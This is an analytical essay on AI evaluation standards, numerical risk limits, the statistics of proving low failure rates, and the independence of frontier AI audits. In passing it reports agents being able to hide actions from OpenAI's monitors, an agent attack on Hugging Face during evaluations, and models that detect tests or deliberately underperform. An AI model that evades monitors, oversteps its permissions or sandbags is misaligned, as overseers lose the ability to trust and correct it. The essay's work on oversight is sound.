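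*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) calls for public authorities to set a numerical limit on failures for every high-risk AI system, comparable to the limit in aviation, where a function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. It objects that no major framework for regulating AI defines "acceptable risk" as a number. Researchers at Princeton University also recommended to NIST that reliability thresholds inform deployment decisions. They would vary the threshold with the agent's role, since an agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

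Others doubt that anyone can demonstrate such low rates for a large neural network. OpenAI, for example, doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation.

Aviation supports the numerical side less than it seems to. As Levy and Perl describe it, the limit of one in a billion applies to the aircraft function, while engineers certify its software under DO-178, a standard for how they develop, trace and check code. Levy and Perl add that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified this way, but their source dates from 2011. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software correctly followed a dangerous specification.

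### The proposed standards

Most written standards for AI testing concern method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. *Best Practice*, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

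The EU's Code of Practice has an appendix on evaluations. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, was written with self-driving cars in mind.

| Standard | Proposed by | What it covers | What it requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 (draft) | NIST | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents | Stated objectives, a documented protocol, measures of uncertainty, and claims no broader than the results | Voluntary |
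| Best practice of July 2026 | International Network | Automated tests of models by outside evaluators | A precise definition of what the test measures, separate data for tuning and testing, and full logs | Guidance only |
| Appendix 3 of the EU Code's safety and security chapter | Experts convened by the European Commission | Evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Voluntary to sign, but signatories can use the Code to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act |
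| STREAM | McCaslin and colleagues | Published reports of chemical and biological evaluations | Enough detail for outsiders to judge the test and the conclusion | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Underwriters Laboratories | Self-driving vehicles and similar products | A safety case, with indicators to monitor in use | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it |

None of the five sets a maximum failure rate. UL 4600 comes closest to combining the two views. It requires the developer to choose measurable indicators and to treat a breach after release as a sign that the safety case contains a mistake, but it also lets the developer choose the values that count as a breach.

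The International Network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator can follow every recommendation and still not know how many clean runs are enough. The guidance also excludes tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The scope claim falls under both exclusions, although the network thinks many of its practices apply to agents too.

NIST is filling some of the gaps one type of test at a time. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announced on November 24, invites comments on a draft until February 22. ("SI" is short for super intelligence.)

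Even a well-run test can't determine what result is acceptable. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which the company Scale AI developed with NIST's centre for AI testing. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 percent correctly. Better methods could make that figure more accurate, but someone would still have to decide whether it is too high.

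### What sound methods require

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says NIST wants evaluators to begin by documenting what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. They should also record whether a benchmark measures the capability directly or by proxy. A developer could follow this advice without setting a pass mark, for example by writing only that the result will help decide whether an agent may work on the payments program.

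The International Network's glossary describes a stricter form of preregistration, in which evaluators document, review and approve both the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model. Writing the draft report with blanks for the numbers would make the team think about what it would conclude from each possible result.

An evaluation can fail any one of the EU Code's three requirements while meeting the other two. Internal validity means that a result is correct for the conditions of the test and isn't explained by a bug, a scoring error or a shortcut. For the payments agent, evaluators would have to read logs for signs of cheating, compare an automated grader with human reviewers on a sample, and try several wordings of the same instruction. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording or format switched leading models between refusing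 harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5 to 20 percent. If an evaluator tests only one wording, the result may depend on that wording.

Evaluators also have to divide their jobs between tuning and the final test. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests reserving 20 to 30 percent for the final test. At that ratio, the developer of the payments agent would need about 1,600 to 2,400 jobs to have 473 for the registered test. The network notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than the percentage, so a safety evaluator would do better to fix the size of the final test first and tune on the rest.

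External validity requires tasks, instructions and tools that resemble real use. The network also wants evaluators to report any sign that a model recognised the test.

To make a result reproducible, evaluators need to record enough detail for someone else to get a consistent result. The record should include the model version, the settings, the exact version of the test code and the company that served the model, since providers can run the same model in ways that change its abilities. Outputs can vary even with the randomness setting at zero, so evaluators should expect similar rates rather than identical answers. A reproducible result can still be wrong, because a second team that uses the same faulty answer key will repeat the error.

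### Why testing can't reach very low rates

An evaluator who meets all three requirements still needs roughly 3,000 clean runs to support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, and a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many runs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out what this means for critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Nobody can test a program long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years.

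A clean record also predicts less than people tend to assume. Suppose an observer starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely and then watches a program run for *t* hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without one is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After a system has run for any period without a violation, the chance that it will run equally long again without one is only one half. For example, a payments agent that has just completed a 3,000-run test without a violation has about a 50 percent chance of getting through the next 3,000 runs without one, and about a 0.3 percent chance of getting through the next million.

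*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95 percent confidence that a self-driving fleet is no worse, its developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A test that allowed one death would need about 435 million miles. The calculation assumes that the cars stay the same throughout, so a major software update could mean starting again.

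Software agents are easier to test in that a developer can run thousands of copies at once. It is harder to find enough different, realistic tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Even if all of them had been independent and free of violations, the result would have supported an upper limit on the violation rate of only about 1 in 18,000. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million independent tasks with no violations.

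### What prior evidence adds

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have a proof about part of it, or years of experience with earlier versions. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with test results, which can greatly reduce the number of test runs they need.

Suppose the developer of the payments agent is 90 percent sure that the agent never strays. The other 10 percent is the chance that it strays in 1 run in 1,000 or more. After *n* clean runs, the probability that it is the bad kind is at most

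0.1 × 0.999^*n* / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*)

This probability falls below 5 percent after 747 clean runs. A developer who started out 50 percent confident would need 2,943 clean runs, almost as many as in the original test. One who started out 95 percent confident would need none, because that confidence already meets the standard.

Using a starting belief to reduce the evidence needed assumes that the belief is justified for this agent. A proof about the permission checker doesn't justify it if the agent can reach the tools without going through the checker. Experience with an earlier model may not carry over either. Anyone who had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's record in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation would have been much too confident about its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

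The result also depends on how often the developer believes a good agent strays. In the calculation above, a good agent never strays. If a good agent instead strays in 1 run in 2,000, which is still within the limit, 747 clean runs leave about a 7 percent chance that the tested agent is bad.

Littlewood and Strigini considered other grounds for confidence, including experience with similar products, formal proofs and designs with several independently written versions of a program. They concluded that none of these could make up the difference between what testing can show and a target of one in a billion. They were discussing conventional software, which engineers write line by line and can inspect. Developers probably can't justify stronger starting beliefs about a large language model.

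### A certificate for a braking system

Levy and Perl propose a way to certify a neural network without examining its internal workings. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure (δ) and the range of conditions in which that limit applies (ε). The developer then has to show statistically that the network stays within the limit. The best part of the proposal is that the company that wants to sell the system no longer chooses the limit it has to meet.

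Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. The brake relies on a network that recognises pedestrians in camera images. Certification would go like this:

1. The developer draws a random sample of images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. A program makes many altered copies of each image, with random glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise.
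3. For each copy, it records how confident the network is in the strongest wrong answer.
4. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), transforms them if they don't, and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
5. It averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. The network passes only if the total is no higher than δ.

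The authority can divide the limit among conditions, weighting each by how often cars meet it. If ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ are the weights for glare, scratches and noise, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the failure probabilities in those conditions, the rule is

ω₁*p*₁ + ω₂*p*₂ + ω₃*p*₃ ≤ δ

A network can therefore fail more often with a scratched lens than with ordinary sensor noise if scratches are uncommon.

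The braking example contains no sample size and no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance. For their target and 99 percent confidence, the calculation gives

*n* ≥ ln 100 / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

even if the estimated failure rate is zero. A computer that checked a billion images a second would need about 73 years. Counting clean trials, as in the tests described earlier, would take about 4.6 billion at the same confidence, so the proposed formula requires 500 million times as many. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and may force developers to abandon safe models. A tighter formula would help, but it would still leave a test with billions of images.

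The units don't match either, because the target is a rate per hour and the procedure estimates a probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a single mistake could cause a crash and mistakes were independent, the probability of a mistake on each image could be at most about 1 in 100 trillion.

The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is just as demanding. On that curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of 1,000 scores will usually contain only one or two beyond three. The sample can confirm the curve's shape near the middle, but not far out in the tail, where the failures happen and there are no data.

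Earlier tests of the method don't resolve this. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1 percent of exact calculations. On a language task with random typing errors, the scores failed the test for a normal distribution, but one estimate was still close, at 94.44 percent compared with a true figure of 94.61. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as the target. Levy and Perl accept that the method can't support a formal certificate when the scores aren't normally distributed, and that with language models they often aren't.

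A certificate also applies only to the conditions that the authority listed. If the list covered only glare, scratches and noise, the certified failure rate doesn't hold when the car drives in snow. Levy and Perl would add a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and brings the car to a safe state. The monitor can fail too, so the safety argument would have to include its failure rate.

The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, because the method averages over random disturbances, while an attacker looks for the worst one. It is therefore poorly suited to the catastrophes that developers' safety frameworks describe, in which a malicious person or a capable agent searches for a way past the safeguards.

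### Numbers for catastrophic risk

Proposed limits on catastrophic risk are hard to compare because they concern different events. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set a limit for industrial sites in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Buhl and colleagues used another in a sketch of a safety case. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Winter 2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI companies for proof that they could meet a third.

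| Source | Event | Highest acceptable chance per year | Expected deaths per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | An industrial accident that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 |
| Buhl and colleagues (illustration only) | An event caused by one model that kills 1,000 people or more | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |
| Russell | Loss of control over AI | 1 in 100 million | 80, if it killed everyone |

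The last column shows the expected deaths each limit allows, calculated by multiplying the limit by the smallest number of deaths it covers, or by 8 billion for Russell's. His limit is the lowest, but it allows by far the most expected deaths because the event could kill so many more people. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths would want an even lower limit.

The total risk these limits allow also depends on what they apply to. If fifty models each had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1 in 200,000. The braking target is per hour, so a million cars that each drove an hour a day would together have about one failure every three years. A regulator who sets a number therefore has to specify whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry, and over what period.

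The main objection is that nobody can measure these risks for AI. There is no record of past catastrophes to count, so experts have to estimate the steps that might lead to one. If an estimate multiplies three uncertain numbers, each of which could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. A company could then choose defensible assumptions that put its model just below the limit.

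*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise. Companies would use limits on risk to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, then base decisions about particular models mainly on whether they have those capabilities. This makes sense while risk estimates are so unreliable, and it requires companies to explain why they set a capability threshold where they did. Its weakness is that companies may still use an unreliable estimate to set the threshold, where fewer people will notice it.

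### Dividing a target into parts

Defenders of numerical targets can reply that society accepts some level of risk whether or not anyone writes it down. Levy and Perl compare their limit to a speed limit, through which society implicitly accepts some deaths in return for faster travel. Stating the accepted risk as a number is better than leaving it implicit in a developer's judgement, because critics can then dispute it.

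They can also reply that a target doesn't have to be directly measurable, because engineers can divide it into parts that are. Suppose the limit for the payments agent is one permanent loss of customer records in 10 million runs. The developer could try to show three things:

- The agent attempts a deletion in at most 1 run in 1,000.
- The permission checker misses at most 1 in 100 of those attempts.
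- The backup fails in at most 1 in 100 of the cases that the checker misses.

The three limits multiply to 1 in 10 million. Testing the parts separately, with no failures, would take about 3,000, 300 and 300 trials, instead of 30 million to test the combined limit directly. Each test has a 5 percent chance of passing a part exactly at its limit, so the developer could be at least 85 percent confident that all three limits hold.

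The third test has to use cases that the checker missed. If the developer tests the backup on ordinary deletions instead, the multiplication is valid only if the checker and the backup fail independently. An agent that gets past the checker with a stolen administrator password may be able to erase the backup with the same password. If the backup always failed in those cases, the true risk would be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the limit. Such errors can make a precise figure worthless, as critics of numerical targets say, but reviewers can see where to look for them when the parts of the calculation are written out.

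Part of the disagreement is about values, and no experiment can determine how much risk the public should accept. Researchers could test the other part, which is whether estimates built from the rates of separate events are accurate enough to use. They would need failures common enough to count. In a sandbox, they could weaken the safeguards until the agent attempts a deletion in 1 run in 20, the checker misses 1 attempt in 10, and the backup fails in 1 ordinary test in 10. Multiplying these rates gives 1 expected loss in 2,000 runs, or 20 in 40,000. If the backup always failed when the checker did, there would be about 200 losses.

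Several teams would register estimates before the runs, without seeing one another's, and repeat the exercise on many different systems. If their estimates were usually within a factor of three of the actual count, regulators would have good reason to set numerical limits for failures with similar causes. If the estimates often differed by a factor of a hundred, a developer's claim to have met a limit of 1 in 10 million would mean very little, and regulators would do better to judge the developer's methods and argument.

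## Who should check the evidence?

Regulators have to know that the evidence is genuine, whether they judge developers by numbers or by methods. A published report of 3,000 clean runs could describe the only test a developer ran or the best of four. People disagree about whether developers' own testing is enough or whether private auditors or governments should verify it.

The case for relying on developers is that they know their systems best and can test every version as they build it. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside evaluations as a supplement to those the company runs under its own framework. Developers also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

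The same review is good evidence against relying on developers alone. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system at the time and might have found some of these flaws itself. It says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

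### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in detail for private auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent experts with access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. They think this would keep companies from "grading their own homework" without depending entirely on governments' expertise and speed. Some of the authors work for organisations that would probably do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

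They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An assurance level states how much confidence an audit supports and which assumptions it leaves unchecked. The costs are loose estimates:

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What auditors still assume | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several model versions, their written reasoning, and a little internal information | Most of what the company tells them is true | Early pilots completed |
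| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Safety cases, sample logs, records of computing use, and interviews across the company | The samples are representative, and nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their internal workings, and any process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
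| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has compromised the hardware supply chain or found a completely new way to cheat | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The dates for the top two levels depend on large investments starting soon. AAL-4 draws on methods for verifying arms-control treaties and could be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China. Although the paper argues for private auditors, governments would probably have to do some of the hardest work.

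Audits above the first level look beyond a single system, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the company. An auditor might approve a payments agent that customers use while the developer's staff run a version with broader permissions. The developer might also give the agent a new tool a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change.

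METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies rather than particular models. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared information about how they used and monitored AI. They also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

### Auditing the scope claim

Suppose the developer of the payments agent gives an auditor at each level the same report of 3,000 runs without a violation, and claims a violation rate below 1 in 1,000.

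The AAL-1 auditor could test the agent on 300 new jobs. If all the runs were clean, the auditor could reject violation rates above 1 percent on jobs of that kind. But an agent that leaves its scope in 1 run in 200, five times the developer's limit, would have about a 22 percent chance of completing all 300 without a violation. The auditor could report that in three weeks they found no sign that the agent leaves its scope, but they couldn't confirm that the developer's 3,000 runs took place as described, or that the developer hadn't run other tests.

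At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat some of the runs, read a sample of the logs, ask staff how they chose the jobs, and check that customers get the version that was tested. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting in the areas examined.

Fraud is harder to find. Suppose the developer had relabelled seven violations as clean, enough to turn a fail into a pass. An auditor who read 300 of the 3,000 logs at random would have about a 52 percent chance of finding at least one of the seven. Raising that to 95 percent would mean reading about 1,050 logs. Even an auditor who read all 3,000 wouldn't learn about a second test whose logs the developer had hidden.

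An AAL-3 auditor would watch tests as they happened and could conclude that there was very probably no hidden test and that later updates hadn't invalidated the result. This conclusion would be wrong if somebody had tampered with the monitoring. An AAL-4 auditor could reach the same conclusion even if the developer was trying hard to cheat.

A higher assurance level doesn't make the test stronger. Even at AAL-4, 3,000 runs without a failure support an upper limit of only 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, and only if the agent behaves the same when it suspects a test. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to look for models that deliberately underperform, but their levels mainly grade how much an auditor has to trust the company. A customer could therefore learn more from an AAL-1 audit of a realistic test than from an AAL-3 audit of an easy one.

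### Letting auditors choose the criteria

An auditor who only checks whether a developer met its own criterion can end up endorsing a poor criterion. If xAI had hired an auditor to verify that its models' dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2, the public would have learned very little from a pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose the metrics, decide how to draw out the behaviour in question, and set the criteria for success or failure. They warn that a narrow scope lets companies meet commitments "in form but not in substance". An auditor of the payments agent could add a criterion covering the deletion of customer records inside the permitted folder, which the developer's literal definition allows.

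They also recommend that auditors preregister their questions, metrics and criteria for success. This protects the developer as well as the public, because an auditor who sets the pass mark afterwards could choose one that pleases or embarrasses the client. Auditors should also be free to widen an audit when they discover something unexpected, which is compatible with preregistration if they label the extra findings as exploratory.

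Frontier AI has no generally accepted, detailed audit criteria, so two auditors are free to choose different definitions of scope and could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same agent. Brundage and colleagues want experts to develop common criteria. They would also let companies correct factual errors in a draft, and would keep the companies' responses on record. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

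### Internal audit

Some checks are easier for a team that works inside the company all year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board. Listed companies and banks already have such teams. These teams are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information, and they can examine risks from models that the company uses but hasn't released.

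Gomez and colleagues compare audits of three layers. Audits of the model give the most direct information about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems check whether logging, access controls and monitoring work in practice. Audits of governance check who can approve a release or override a safeguard. They are the cheapest and stay valid the longest.

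An internal team may help most at the middle layer. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active during the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and an internal auditor could check that such monitors are active before every evaluation. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audits only once a year could release three models between audits.

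The main limitation of internal audit is that the auditors work for the company they review. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this concern and suggest that an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give credible assurance. They are right when the public has to rely on the verdict, but an internal team can still help a board find faults early, even if nobody outside the company would accept its reports as proof.

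### Why paid auditors may be lenient

Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee independence. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposes that the government set safety standards and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that opted in would get partial protection from liability. Scholl objects in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that these verifiers would compete to satisfy the government's minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as possible.

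He compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks packaged loans and paid agencies to rate the packages. If an agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take its business to a more lenient competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival, whereas an agency that stayed strict would have lost customers immediately.

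Letting developers choose their auditors can do damage even if no auditor lowers its standards. Suppose three auditors would wrongly pass an unsafe agent 5, 10 and 40 percent of the time. A developer that knows this can choose the third and give its unsafe agent a 40 percent chance of passing. Random assignment would lower that chance to about 18 percent. Over time the lenient auditor would also win more business, which would put pressure on the other two to be more lenient.

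The comparison fits today's AI evaluators less closely, because many are nonprofits and some accept no payment from the companies they assess. But even unpaid evaluators need access to the companies' models, and Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may avoid findings that could cost them access to future models.

### Ways to make auditors more independent

The easiest remedy is disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Readers can then treat a report with more caution, but they can't tell how much the conflict affected it.

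Other professions treat a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees as a possible threat to independence. This limit may be impractical for AI auditors because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor paid equally by five developers would get 20 percent of its fees from each.

Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve audit methods. That is a serious problem for Fathom's proposal, which relies on this competition, but a public body could assign audits and separately fund research into better methods.

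Someone other than the developer could also pay. Brundage and colleagues discuss insurers, funds run by regulators, and levies on the industry. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have reason to want accurate audits. But an insurer's loss stops at the limit of the policy, which gives it much less reason to investigate disasters that would cost far more. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence about which works.

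They also want an oversight body that can inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials, like the board the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee company audits. The rating agencies had government certification too, so a licence helps only if a bad auditor can lose it quickly. Scholl mentions that FTX's accountants were fined just $745,000.

### Laws and commitments in late 2026

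On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls" in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That wording doesn't specify the evidence, so a company could satisfy it with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker.

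Under California's SB 53, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach is meant to produce evidence for later policy. California still has to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be. SB 53 has inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois.

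Few people can check this evidence, and they move between the organisations involved. *Trust but Verify* discloses that, since working on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives SB 53 incident reports. Long waiting periods between such jobs would protect independence but leave fewer auditors.

The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Governments can also go to court. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that an auditor never saw, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

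### Evaluators inside the companies

The newest arrangement places outside evaluators within the company. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

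OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same month. The company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, which are more open in some ways than the summer review by METR and Redwood:

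| Assessors | Staff and length | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | One person each, three weeks | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary; the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control | Apollo can explain publicly how its work was limited |
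| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions; Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious problem in a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

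Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

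Closer contact could also compromise auditors' judgement. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees was likely to lead to "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University shares that worry but insists that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. Rotating auditors could preserve that access while leaving less time for friendships to influence them.

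Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In early October, OpenAI fired safety and alignment researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for the Hugging Face investigation. He says he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

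OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and says it found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but OpenAI included METR among the assessors it named in November. The researchers also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. A written rule on what employees may tell evaluators would reduce that fear and make real breaches easier to prove.

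### Testing the auditors

Researchers could test whether payment affects verdicts by planting faults in the systems and records that auditors review. For the payments agent, they might add a link that leads out of the permitted folder or remove a day of logs. They would randomly assign some audits to auditors whom the developer chooses and pays, and the rest to auditors whom a public body assigns and pays from a common fund. If the first group reported 60 percent of the faults and the second 80 percent, about 80 faults in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would need more faults if auditors who found one tended to find the others too. They should mix these audits with ordinary ones, because auditors who know they are being tested may take more care.

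Blind repeat audits would test verdicts on real systems. A second auditor would get the same access as the first without knowing the first verdict, and both would register their criteria beforehand. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, since both could miss the same problem. If they disagreed, they would publish the reasons so readers could see whether they had defined the scope differently or one had missed something in the logs.

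Outsiders could check whether developers' own testing is enough by repeating a random sample of developers' tests, including some that had allowed a product launch and some that had little commercial importance. If they rarely overturned a pass in either group, that would be a good reason to rely on developers for claims of the kind tested. If they overturned passes much more often in the launch group, commercial pressure would be a likely explanation.

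Government institutes should do some of the repeats. The UK AI Security Institute reported having more than 100 technical staff in January, compared with an estimated 21 to 50 employees at METR. If government testers found faults that private auditors missed, that would support giving government the job. Otherwise, the case for government would depend on its legal power to demand access and stop a release.
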